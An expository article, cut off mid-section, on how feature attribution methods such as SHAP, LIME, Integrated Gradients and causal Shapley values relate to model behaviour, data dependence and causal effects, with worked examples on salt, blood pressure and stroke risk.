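# What feature attribution can and cannot show when the causal structure is unknown

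## What an attribution computes and what a causal graph adds

Feature attribution methods explain the predictions of machine-learning models. A model might use features such as a patient's age, blood pressure and daily salt intake to compute the probability of a stroke within ten years. An attribution method gives each feature a score meant to measure how much it contributed to that prediction. The best-known methods, SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients, work even when a model is too large for anyone to follow its arithmetic, such as a neural network or an ensemble of hundreds of decision trees. Developers use the scores to find faults in a model. Researchers also use them to study the outcome the model predicts, which raises the question of what causes that outcome.

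Suppose salt intake gets a high score in a model that predicts strokes. One reader concludes that the model's output depends on the salt figure, so that entering a different number would change the predicted probability. Another concludes that salt intake carries information about the target, the real event that the model tries to predict, so that knowing how much salt people eat helps predict who will have a stroke. A third starts eating less salt, assuming that changing the feature in the world would change the target. The first claim is about the model, the second is about the data and the third is about the world, and any of them can be true while another is false.

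A classifier's output can depend on a feature that has no causal effect on the label. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism, with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. One of the words behind its predictions was "Posting", which occurred in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them in the atheism group. The word was therefore informative about the label in that collection, but adding it to a message about Christianity would not have changed the message's subject.

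### Three meanings of "irrelevant"

In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) made the differences exact by defining when a feature is irrelevant in each sense. Here $f$ is the model, $Y$ is the target, $X_j$ is the feature and $X_{-j}$ is all the other features.

- The functional null concerns the model. $X_j$ is null if $f(x) = g(x_{-j})$ for every input $x$ and some function $g$, so that $f$ never makes use of it. A local version requires this only in a neighbourhood of one input, and a pointwise version only that the slope $\partial f/\partial x_j$ be zero there. The global null implies the local one, which implies the pointwise one.
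- The statistical null concerns the data. $X_j$ is marginally null if it is independent of $Y$, and conditionally null if it is independent of $Y$ given $X_{-j}$, that is, if it adds nothing to what the other features already reveal.
- The causal null concerns the world. $X_j$ is null if $P(Y \mid do(X_j = x_j))$ is the same for every value $x_j$. The notation $do(\cdot)$, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, stands for setting a variable from outside.

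People who care mainly about accuracy can also use a risk-based null, under which dropping the feature does not raise the lowest error that a given class of models can reach. Only the functional definition refers to the fitted model $f$, so the statistical and causal definitions make sense even when no model has been trained.

Suppose that salt raises blood pressure, that high blood pressure causes strokes, and that salt affects strokes in no other way. A model given both features can predict strokes as well as possible using blood pressure alone. Salt is functionally null in a model that does this. It is also conditionally null, since among people with the same blood pressure, knowing their salt intake doesn't help predict who will have a stroke. Yet salt is causally relevant, because eating less of it would prevent some strokes. Raskutti and colleagues give this example in abstract form,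 with variables $X \to M \to Y$.

Some of these definitions agree under special conditions. If an experimenter assigns the feature at random, the marginal statistical null and the causal null are equivalent, because random assignment leaves no other source for a correlation. The functional null and the conditional statistical null agree if the target is an exact, well-behaved function of the features, the model computes that function, and the feature still varies when all the others stay fixed. Ordinary patient records meet neither set of conditions, because no one assigned salt intake at random and chance affects who has a stroke.

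### How the main methods arrive at a score

The simplest attribution score is the gradient of the predicted probability at the example being explained, which Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) proposed in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*. Each entry is the rate at which the probability changes when one feature increases slightly and the others stay fixed. A positive entry means that a small increase in the feature raises the probability, and a larger magnitude means a stronger effect.

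A gradient describes a function only near the point where it is computed. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the one-feature example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays flat after that. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, even though moving the feature from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. The same thing happens in real networks. When Raskutti and colleagues explained a classifier of handwritten digits, its gradient maps were almost blank for the images it recognised with the most confidence.

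LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, replaces the slope by a regression. To explain the label of a text, the program makes many copies with randomly chosen words missing, runs the model on each copy, and gives each copy a weight that falls with its distance from the original. It then fits a small linear model to the outputs, and the coefficients are the scores. Formally, the explanation is the $g$ that minimises

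$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 ,$$

where $z$ runs over the altered copies, $z'$ records which words each copy still has, $\pi_x(z)$ is the weight for closeness to $x$, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity, for instance by capping the number of words. For images the pieces are patches of similar pixels instead of words. The user chooses how quickly the weight falls off, and so decides what "local" means.

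Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues put forward, collects slopes along a route. The user picks a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of any signal, such as a black image, and the method adds up the gradients on the straight line from $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

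On the flat function above, with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 for the first half of the route and 0 for the second, so the score is $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$, the whole change in the output. Integrated Gradients scores always sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. A feature that the function never uses gets zero, but a used feature can also get zero, because positive and negative slopes along the route can cancel. For example, with $f(x) = x(1-x)$, baseline 0 and input 1, the score is zero even though the output depends on $x$.

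Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a joint payoff among players. The features take the place of the players. Let $v(S)$ be the payoff when only the features in the set $S$ take part, and let the $n$ features join one at a time. Each feature gets credit for the change in $v$ at the moment it joins, and its Shapley value is the average of that credit over all possible orders:

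$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

With two features, the Shapley value averages over only two orders. Take $f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, x_2)$, a baseline of $(0,0)$ and the input $(1,3)$, and let any feature outside $S$ keep its baseline value. Then $v$ is 0 with no features, $\min(1,0) = 0$ with only the first, $\min(0,3) = 0$ with only the second, and 1 with both. The feature added last gets the full credit of 1, and each feature is last in one of the two orders, so each has a Shapley value of $\tfrac12$. Integrated Gradients instead follows the straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,3)$. The first coordinate is always the smaller one along that line, so the slope in the second is zero and the first feature gets all the credit. Both answers satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues, who worked out this case,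 admitted that it is "somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other".

Lundberg and Lee (2017) made Shapley values popular in machine learning under the name SHAP, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They proved that, once $v$ is fixed, Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties: the scores account for the whole prediction, absent features score zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. They also found weights that make a LIME-style regression return exactly these values.

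### What the model predicts from half its inputs

The proof takes $v$ as given, but in practice the user has to choose it. A trained model needs a number for every feature, so it has no output for "blood pressure known, salt unknown" until the user supplies a rule, called the value function, for handling the missing features. Each of the three main rules has a kind of Shapley value named after it. Here $x_S$ stands for the known features and $X_{\bar S}$ for the missing ones.

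- Marginal: $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$, with the missing features drawn from the data without regard to the known ones.
- Conditional: $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$, with the missing features drawn from examples that share the known values.
- Causal: $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$, with the missing features responding to the known ones as a causal graph of the world dictates.

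The rules can give different scores for the same prediction, as a numerical example shows. Let $x_1$ be salt intake and $x_2$ blood pressure, both measured as deviations from the average, and let the model be $f = 4x_2$, in percentage points of stroke risk above or below the mean. Suppose that people with salt intake $x_1$ have an average blood pressure of $0.5x_1$. The patient has $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1.5$, so the model puts the risk 6 points above average. Under every rule, $v$ is 0 when nothing is known and 6 when blood pressure is known, with or without salt. The rules differ only in what they predict from salt alone. Under the marginal rule, knowing the salt intake leaves blood pressure at its average, so $v(\{1\}) = 0$, and salt scores 0 and blood pressure 6. Under the conditional rule, the expected blood pressure at a salt intake of 2 is 1, so $v(\{1\}) = 4$. Salt then scores $\tfrac12(4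 - 0) + \tfrac12(6 - 6) = 2$ and blood pressure scores the remaining 4. The causal rule gives the same scores as the conditional rule, provided that salt really does raise blood pressure.

So salt can have a Shapley value of 2 even if the model doesn't use it. Researchers disagree about whether this is a defect or what the method should do. Both views can be traced to Lundberg and Lee's paper, which defined SHAP by the conditional rule but then, to make the calculation manageable, assumed that features are independent and computed the marginal one.

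Researchers use the word "interventional" for different rules. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguished a patient's real features from the numbers entered into the program. Overwriting one entry leaves the others unchanged, so intervening on the program's inputs amounts to the marginal rule. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) uses the word in this sense when it contrasts "interventional" (marginal) with "observational" (conditional) Shapley values, and the survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, also pairs "interventional" with "marginal". But an intervention can also act on the patient. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) developed that version in *Causal Shapley Values* and called it "causal" because "interventional" already had its other meaning.

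Not everyone followed them. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) uses "interventional value function" for interventions on a causal graph of the world. It also takes the target as the payoff, $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$, whereas Heskes and colleagues take the model's output. The formula is ambiguous too. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) equates marginal averaging with $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$, which Heskes and colleagues use for the causal rule, so readers have to check whether the $do$ acts on the program's inputs or on the world. According to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), the marginal rule matches an intervention under a causal graph with no dependencies among the features. That condition is stronger than necessary, because the two match whenever no feature causes another.

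### Causal graphs, and setting against observing

A causal graph is a diagram in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly causes, and following the arrows never leads back to the starting variable. Three variables are enough to show the most important patterns.

In a chain such as salt → blood pressure → stroke, salt and stroke correlate because salt affects stroke through blood pressure. The correlation disappears among people with the same blood pressure.

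A confounder is a common cause of two variables. Age makes people buy reading glasses and also makes strokes more likely (glasses ← age → stroke). People with reading glasses therefore have more strokes, though the glasses don't cause them. Here too, the correlation disappears when we compare only people of the same age.

A collider is a variable that two arrows in a causal graph point to. High blood pressure and clotting disorders both cause strokes, so stroke is a collider (blood pressure → stroke ← clotting disorder). Even if the two causes are unrelated in the general population, they are correlated among stroke patients, because a patient with normal blood pressure must have had the stroke for some other reason, which makes a clotting disorder more likely. Looking only at cases that share a value of the collider creates this correlation. The same mechanism explains suppressors, which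 are features that improve a prediction by cancelling noise in another feature.

Confounding shows most clearly why $do(X = x)$ differs from observing $X = x$. In an invented example, half the population is old and half young, 90% of the old and 10% of the young own reading glasses, and the ten-year risk of a stroke is 15% for the old and 5% for the young. Nine in ten people with glasses are old, so the risk for people with glasses is $0.9 \times 15\% + 0.1 \times 5\% = 14\%$. The same calculation gives 6% for people without glasses. These are the observed risks, $P(Y \mid X = x)$, and a model whose only input is glasses ownership should output them. An intervention, as *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (2025) explains, breaks the arrows into $X$ and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. If everybody were given glasses, ownership would no longer depend on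 age, the population would still be half old and half young, and the risk would be 10%. It would also be 10% if nobody had glasses, so glasses have no causal effect on stroke risk despite the observed difference of 8 percentage points.

If the data record age, an analyst can calculate the 10% without an experiment by taking the risk in each age group and averaging the groups by their share of the population. But the analyst first needs the causal graph to choose which variables to adjust for in this way. Adjusting for age removes a spurious effect of glasses, while the same calculation with blood pressure would remove a real effect of salt.

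The table compares the definitions of irrelevance, assuming a model that predicts as well as the recorded features allow. Its last row gives a simple example of a collider, in which two fair coins are tossed and the target equals 1 if exactly one shows heads.

| Feature | Does the model's output depend on it? | Does it carry information about the target by itself? | Does it add information to the other features? | Does changing it change the target? |
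|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt, blood pressure recorded | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reading glasses, age not recorded | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reading glasses, age recorded | No | Yes | No | No |
| One of the two coins | Yes | No | Yes | Not by itself |

Raskutti and colleagues built versions of all four cases into simulations in which they knew the true response function. They list features of the coin type as causally relevant, which fits an intervention on both coins better than it fits their own definition, because fixing the first coin while the second stays random leaves the target at even odds. The methods disagreed sharply on the chain. SAGE, which computes Shapley values of a model's error instead of its output, gave high importance to the upstream features, because they help whenever the later links are missing from the set $S$. The true response function did not use those features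 at all, so Integrated Gradients, applied to that function, necessarily gave them zero. The SAGE scores are therefore wrong as an account of what the function uses, but the upstream features they picked out are real causes of the target.

The causal graph is seldom known outside simulations. Researchers can draw it from knowledge of the field or use causal discovery algorithms, which infer arrows from data under further assumptions. But data gathered for prediction often lack the common causes, and even complete data may fit several graphs. Experts can also disagree. For example, Heskes and colleagues describe two rival explanations for the correlation between obesity and sleep apnea, a shared genetic predisposition and a loop in which each makes the other worse.

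For the patient with the salty diet, the same model and data give different causal Shapley values depending on why salt intake and blood pressure are correlated. If salt raises blood pressure, the values are 2 for salt and 4 for blood pressure. If the two are correlated only because some unrecorded habit or gene affects both, then changing salt intake would not change blood pressure, and the values are 0 for salt and 6 for blood pressure.

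## The view that attributions describe the model's own inputs

We know that the numbers entered into the program cause the number that comes out, even if nobody knows how salt intake, blood pressure and strokes affect one another. Janzing and colleagues argue that attribution scores should describe only this relation between the program's inputs and its output. They therefore consider the marginal rule correct in itself, although Lundberg and Lee computed it only as an approximation to the conditional rule.

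An earlier version of the argument concerned audits of automated decisions. In *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (2016), Datta, Sen and Zick imagined a program that helps a moving company hire staff. Its inputs include gender and the ability to lift heavy weights, which correlate with each other and with the program's decisions. The company could defend a preference for strong applicants as a business necessity, but not a preference for men, so an auditor has to find out which input the program uses. Correlations can't settle this, so the auditor replaces each woman's gender entry with a random value. The program still approves 20% of the women. When the auditor randomizes lifting ability instead, the hiring of women goes up by 20%, which shows that the program rejected women because of the entry for lifting ability.

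Datta and colleagues define the influence of input $i$ on a quantity $Q$, such as the share of women approved, as

$$\iota(i) = Q(X) - Q(X_{-i}U_i),$$

where $X_{-i}U_i$ is the original data with an independent random draw $U_i$ in place of input $i$. Because the draw is independent, it breaks the correlation between that input and all the others.

Changing one input at a time can miss a joint effect. Suppose a classifier approves only people who are both old and rich. For someone young and poor, changing only age or only income makes no difference, but changing both does. This is common in practice. Datta and colleagues trained a classifier on a standard dataset of personal attributes and incomes, and for more than half of the 19,537 people they examined, no single input had any influence on the outcome. They therefore randomised whole sets of inputs and used the Shapley value to divide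 the effect among them. For one person's prediction, this method gives the marginal Shapley value, and it was published a year before SHAP.

### Why the arrows among real features drop out

Janzing and colleagues represented their distinction between real features and model inputs in a causal graph, where each true feature $\tilde X_j$ has a corresponding input $X_j$. They then derived the marginal rule in four steps.

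1. Normally $X_j = \tilde X_j$, so an arrow runs from each true feature to its input, and arrows run from all the inputs to the output $f(X)$. The true features may cause one another or share hidden causes in any way at all.
2. The intervention $do(X_S = x_S)$ overwrites the inputs in the set $S$. It cuts the arrows from $\tilde X_S$ to $X_S$ and changes nothing else in the graph.
3. No arrow runs from one input to another, or from an input back to the patient. The remaining inputs therefore keep the distribution they had: $P(X_{\bar S} \mid do(X_S = x_S)) = P(X_{\bar S})$.
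4. Averaging the output over that distribution gives $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$, which is the marginal rule.

Typing a lower salt figure into the program does not lower the patient's blood pressure, even if eating less salt would. The calculation therefore ignores causal relations among the true features. The inputs outside $S$ keep their correlations with one another, so an attribution method based on this view draws their values together from the same patient's record.

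If the analyst observes that a patient's salt figure is high, rather than overwriting it, the arrow from $\tilde X_j$ to $X_j$ stays in place, so the figure is evidence about the patient and therefore about her blood pressure. The conditional rule uses that evidence. According to Janzing and colleagues, this mixes the influence of the salt entry with the influence of everything that correlates with it.

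### Two features that are always equal

Their main example is the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, where the second feature has no effect on the output. Half the data is $(0,0)$ and half is $(1,1)$, so the two features are always equal. The value functions at the input $(1,1)$ are as follows.

| Known features | Conditional $v$ | Marginal $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First only | 1 | 1 |
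| Second only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The rules differ only when the second feature alone is known. Under the conditional rule, learning that $x_2 = 1$ reveals that $x_1 = 1$, so the expected output rises to 1. The second feature then has a Shapley value of $\tfrac12(1 - 0.5) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = 0.25$, and the first feature gets 0.25 by the same calculation. Under the marginal rule, setting $x_2$ to 1 leaves the first feature at its average, so the second feature gets 0 and the first gets 0.5.

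A basic property of Shapley values is that a player who never changes the payoff gets nothing. The conditional result satisfies this property, despite appearing to break it, because the payoff is $v$, and the second feature changes $v$ under the conditional rule. Janzing and colleagues reply that a person who wants an explanation cares whether the feature changes $f$.

*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* adds that, for two features, the conditional scores are an average over two causal graphs. In one, the first feature causes the second and gets all the credit for what they share. In the other, the second causes the first and gets that credit. For the duplicated features, the first feature would score 0.5 under one graph and 0 under the other, which averages to 0.25. The conditional rule thus avoids choosing a causal graph only by averaging two that can't both be right. Defenders of conditional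 sampling answer that they want to know what a feature reveals, which requires no causal graph.

Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments, but these add little to the argument. They used linear functions, took $\alpha_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$ as the true contribution of a feature with coefficient $\alpha_j$, and found that marginal Shapley values came closer to it than conditional ones. For a linear function, the marginal Shapley value is exactly that expression, so the experiments measured how far conditional values depart from marginal ones. Anyone who prefers the conditional rule would reject this definition of the true contribution.

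If the calculation is exact, a non-zero marginal score proves that the output depends on the feature for at least some inputs, but a score of zero does not prove that the model ignores the feature. In a linear model, a patient whose blood pressure is exactly average gets a score of zero for it, however heavily the model relies on blood pressure. Janzing and colleagues accept this because the scores explain why a prediction differs from the average prediction, and an average value does not contribute to that difference. The scores for the same patient and model can therefore change when the analyst compares her with a different population.

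### Inputs that never occur

The marginal rule doesn't need the causal graph, but its scores depend on how the function behaves on inputs that never occur. To find $v$ for the second of the duplicated features, a program sets $x_2$ to 1 and draws $x_1$ from the data, so half the time it evaluates the function at $(0,1)$, a combination that never occurs. The functions $f = x_1$, $f = x_2$ and $f = \tfrac12(x_1 + x_2)$ agree on every example in the data, so training can't favour one for its accuracy. Yet their marginal scores at $(1,1)$ are 0.5 and 0 for the first, 0 and 0.5 for the second, and 0.25 each for the third.

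Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, studied the same problem in permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values among the examples and measures how much the model's error grows. They point out that if a medical model uses both gender and pregnancy, shuffling makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

In one simulation, the target was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise, and two of the features had a correlation of 0.9. Random forests and neural networks trained on 2,000 examples ranked these two above three other features with the same true weight, and often above one whose weight was 20% larger. They ranked the features correctly when all ten were independent. Linear models gave the correct ranking in both cases.

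A simpler simulation shows how the error arises. The target was $x_1$ plus noise, so $x_2$ was irrelevant, but the two features were again strongly correlated. A random forest averages many decision trees, each of which divides the inputs into boxes and predicts the average target of the training examples in each box. No training examples lie where $x_1$ is large and $x_2$ is small, so a box covering this corner must extend into a region that has examples. In some trees, that region is where both features are small. The forest's output in the corner therefore varies with $x_2$, and shuffling $x_2$ moves many examples there. Neural networks failed for a different reason. Networks trained on the same kind of data gave widely different predictions away from that data, and these fluctuations made irrelevant features look important.

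Hooker and Mentch judged the scores against the true weights. The scores are easier to defend as descriptions of the forest, because its output does change with $x_2$ in the empty corner. The simulations show that a score can be correct about a model and still largely reflect behaviour that never affects a real prediction.

Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021) recommend two remedies, and both change the question. One is to remove the feature, or shuffle it before training, then train a new model and compare the errors. On hourly bicycle rental data, temperature looked important under the standard permutation measure but quite unimportant after retraining. Retraining measures how much a learning method needs the feature, so a company would learn little from it about an existing model that relied on temperature. It also means training another model, and the subtitle of their paper, *Unrestricted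 permutation forces extrapolation*, includes the phrase "variable importance requires at least one more model". The other remedy, drawing the shuffled feature conditionally on the rest, keeps the model but gives up the marginal rule. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, find extrapolation errors in all non-trivial approaches to variable importance and also propose a conditional measure among their replacements.

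Text raises the same difficulty. When an attribution method deletes words from a message or a language model's prompt, it creates strings that people rarely write, and it computes its scores partly from the model's outputs for those strings.

Developers can also use a model's unconstrained behavior on such inputs to deceive. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that they can build a model whose explanations hide its reliance on a feature.

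Two of Janzing's co-authors later accepted that off-distribution inputs are a problem. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, keep the intervention but count only the results that fall in a region $\mathcal Z$ where the data lie:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\ X \in \mathcal Z].$$

In practice, a second model is trained to judge whether an input looks real, and outputs for inputs that don't are given little weight. Altering the model outside $\mathcal Z$ then no longer changes the scores. But when two features always move together, no rule that stays on the data can identify which of them the model uses. In the example with duplicated features, if $\mathcal Z$ contains only $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, then setting $x_2$ to 1 leaves $(1,1)$ as the only permitted input, so $v$ is 1 and each feature scores 0.25 again.

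*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* defends the original rule. In one of its examples, a model takes a person's age and whether they hold a driving licence, so marginal sampling produces licence holders under 16. The paper traces the problem to sparse data and to models that extrapolate badly, and regards these as practical faults that developers can at least partly repair. The defence can go further, because the model does return an output for a child with a driving licence, and that output is a fact about the model. It may also matter, since clerks make typing errors, populations change, and attackers choose unusual inputs on purpose. Janzing and colleagues open with image classifiers that fail after tiny changes to a picture, and cite the need to understand such failures as a reason for wanting attributions.

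This reply is convincing for a developer who wants to know how a program will behave on any input, but less so for a patient who wants to know why it rated her as high risk. This is because the attribution score averages over real and impossible patients without showing how much each group contributed. An analyst can at least check how many of the sampled inputs resemble real patients before relying on the score.

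### When an effect on the output is an effect in the world

Janzing and colleagues make no claim about what would happen if the patient changed her diet. To get from the program to the patient, an analyst needs further assumptions, and Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, set out a sufficient group of them. They start from the partial dependence plot, which shows a model's average prediction when the analyst gives everyone the same value of a feature and leaves their other features alone. Its formula, $\mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$, is the marginal value function. It also matches Pearl's back-door adjustment, the general form of the averaging over age groups that gave the true stroke risk for reading glasses:

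$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \int \mathbb{E}[Y \mid x_S, x_{\bar S}]\, dP(x_{\bar S}).$$

If the model's output equals the expected target for every combination of features, $f(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x]$, the two right-hand sides are identical. The plot then shows a real causal effect, provided that the other features meet the back-door criterion. This has two parts:

- $X_S$ must not cause any of the other features, directly or indirectly.
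- The other features must block every path between $X_S$ and $Y$ that begins with an arrow into $X_S$. Holding a confounder fixed blocks such a path, but holding a collider fixed can open one.

Reading glasses meet the criterion if the model includes age. The plot for an accurate model is then flat, as it should be, because glasses have no effect on strokes. If the model leaves out age, the plot shows the spurious difference of 8 percentage points, though it still describes the model correctly.

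Salt fails the first part of the criterion because it raises blood pressure, which is another feature. The plot for salt is flat even though eating less salt would prevent strokes. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) explains that, when a causal model is available, a partial dependence plot shows the natural direct effect, which is the effect of a feature on the output while all the other features keep the values they had before the intervention. Salt has no direct effect in this example, so the flat line is accurate for that effect, but it would mislead someone deciding what to eat.

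Zhao and Hastie applied this reading to house prices in 506 areas of Boston. They assumed that air pollution causes none of the other recorded variables and that those variables block all the back-door paths. Plots from three kinds of model suggested that pollution makes little difference to prices until it reaches a high level, where prices drop. They left open whether the drop was causal or came from unrecorded confounders. In the raw data, prices rose with distance from the city's employment centres, but in the model they fell with distance when the other attributes stayed fixed. Zhao and Hastie suggest that a central location raises a home's value by itself but also exposes the home to things that lower it, such as crime. They warn that such plots can suggest causal hypotheses but can't replace a randomised trial or a carefully designed observational study.

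Shapley values require even stronger assumptions because they combine $v(S)$ for many sets $S$. The back-door result covers all of these sets only if no feature causes another and no hidden common cause connects the features with the target, and few medical records meet those conditions.

Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, ask for less: whether a non-zero effect on the output marks a direct cause of the target, whatever its size. For a feature with values 0 and 1, they take the difference between the model's predictions at 1 and at 0 with the other features fixed, and average it over the data. They prove that this average is non-zero exactly when the feature is a direct cause, under four conditions:

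- The model reproduces the conditional probabilities $P(Y \mid X)$ precisely.
- The data record every relevant variable.
- No feature is an effect of the target.
- The graph and the data are faithful to each other, which means that every independence in the data follows from the graph and the other way round.

Faithfulness rules out cases like the two fair coins. Each coin is a direct cause of the target, but its average effect is zero because turning it over raises the target as often as it lowers it.

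The theorem is attractive because the analyst needs to know only that the target causes none of the features, not how the features affect one another. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, biologists know that gene activity leads to a protein but don't know many of the causal relations among the genes.

The guarantee weakens when some causes are not recorded. If age is missing from the data, reading glasses get a non-zero effect because they stand in for it. Cheng and colleagues count such a proxy as a suitable substitute for the hidden cause. That is reasonable for checking whether a model has picked up a real mechanism, but giving people glasses still does not prevent strokes.

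Other features can get a non-zero effect without being a cause or a proxy. Suppose that people who have been long-sighted since childhood also own reading glasses. Long-sightedness then helps a model that doesn't have age as an input, because it explains why a young person might own glasses, but it neither causes strokes nor stands in for anything that does. A statistical test can remove this feature, since long-sightedness by itself is independent of strokes. Some false causes pass the test, such as those that share hidden causes with other features and the target in certain patterns. Cheng and colleagues report that these were rare in their experiments, which used partly simulated data. They also conclude that the model's effects can't support a causal reading if the target has a hidden direct cause with no recorded cause or other recorded effect, and no test can fix this. For a stroke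 model, the data would need to include every direct cause of a stroke, or at least a cause or another effect of each one that is missing.

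## The view that attributions should follow the data

Supporters of the conditional rule want the scores to measure information, such as how much knowing a patient's salt intake helps someone guess the model's prediction for her. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, point out that the guess with the smallest squared error is the conditional expectation $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in this best guess when the feature becomes known. The conditional rule also fills in missing features only with values that occur together with the known ones, so it never evaluates the model on impossible patients.

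### What a proxy's score reveals and hides

Suppose a lender's model uses only an applicant's postcode, and gives a credit score of 80 to people in the north of a city and 40 to people in the south. Half the applicants belong to one ethnic group, 90% of whom live in the north. The other half belong to a second group, 90% of whom live in the south. For an applicant from the second group who lives in the south, the value functions are as follows.

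| Known about the applicant | Conditional $v$ | Marginal $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 60 |
| Postcode | 40 | 40 |
| Ethnicity | 44 | 60 |
| Both | 40 | 40 |

The average credit score in her ethnic group is $0.1 \times 80 + 0.9 \times 40 = 44$. Ethnicity therefore has a conditional Shapley value of $\tfrac12(44-60) + \tfrac12(40-40) = -8$, and postcode has the remaining $-12$. The marginal values are 0 for ethnicity and $-20$ for postcode.

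The $-8$ shows that information about ethnicity reaches the decision. Members of the second group get 44 on average and members of the first get 76, a gap that the marginal value of 0 does not reflect. But the conditional values do not show which feature the model uses. If the lender's model used only ethnicity, and gave 80 to the first group and 40 to the second, the same applicant would get $-12$ for ethnicity and $-8$ for postcode. If the two groups lived in entirely separate areas, both features would get $-10$ under either model. Conditional values can also mislead the applicant. Someone from the second group who lives in the north gets a credit score of 80, like everyone else there, yet her ethnicity still has a Shapley value of $-8$.

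*True to the Model or True to the Data?* shows the same effect in real data. Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a linear model on 25,535 people from an American health survey to predict death within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index. When they added body mass index to the features to be explained, the conditional rule gave it credit and gave the other features less. They suggest using this to detect hidden reliance on a sensitive feature, though they note that a simple correlation analysis can also find proxies.

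### Explanations that depend only on realistic inputs

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) argues that two models which behave identically on real data should get the same explanation. The data manifold is the region of possible inputs where real examples lie. Suppose the other features determine a person's sex, so that $x_1 = \psi(x_2, \dots, x_n)$. A developer can then replace $x_1$ by $\psi$ throughout the model. The new model ignores the entry for sex but gives every real person the same output as before. The marginal score for sex falls to zero, while the conditional score stays the same.

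They tested this on American census data from 1994. They trained a neural network to predict whether a person earned more than \$50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when the entry for sex changed. The second network was as accurate as the first and made the same prediction for 98.5% of people. Averaged over the data, the marginal score for sex dropped to zero, while the conditional scores were similar for both networks. The zero is accurate because the second network hardly responds to that entry. But an auditor would be wrong to take it as proof that the developer had removed a bias, because nearly everyone gets the same prediction as before.

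Another of their experiments had a known right answer. They generated examples with 20 features that normally agree with one another, apart from some noise. In 1% of the examples, the first five features contradicted the rest, and a detector learned to identify these outliers with perfect accuracy. A correct explanation of an outlier should give its five highest scores to those five features. Marginal Shapley values failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise and for two-thirds when there was more. Conditional values failed far less often. Marginal sampling combines features from different examples, which creates new contradictions that the detector also flags.

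### What the features reveal about the target

For an accurate model, conditional scores also describe the target. If $f(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x]$, then averaging over the missing features gives

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S = x_S],$$

which is the best prediction of the target from the known features alone. Frye and colleagues checked this with a survey in which people's use of ten drugs served to predict whether they had taken LSD. They trained a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 possible sets of features and calculated how much accuracy each feature added on average. The results agreed with the conditional scores of a single forest trained on all ten.

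SAGE applies the same idea to a whole dataset. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, take as the payoff the reduction in the model's average error when the features in $S$ are known:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_\varnothing, Y)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)\bigr], \qquad f_S(x_S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S],$$

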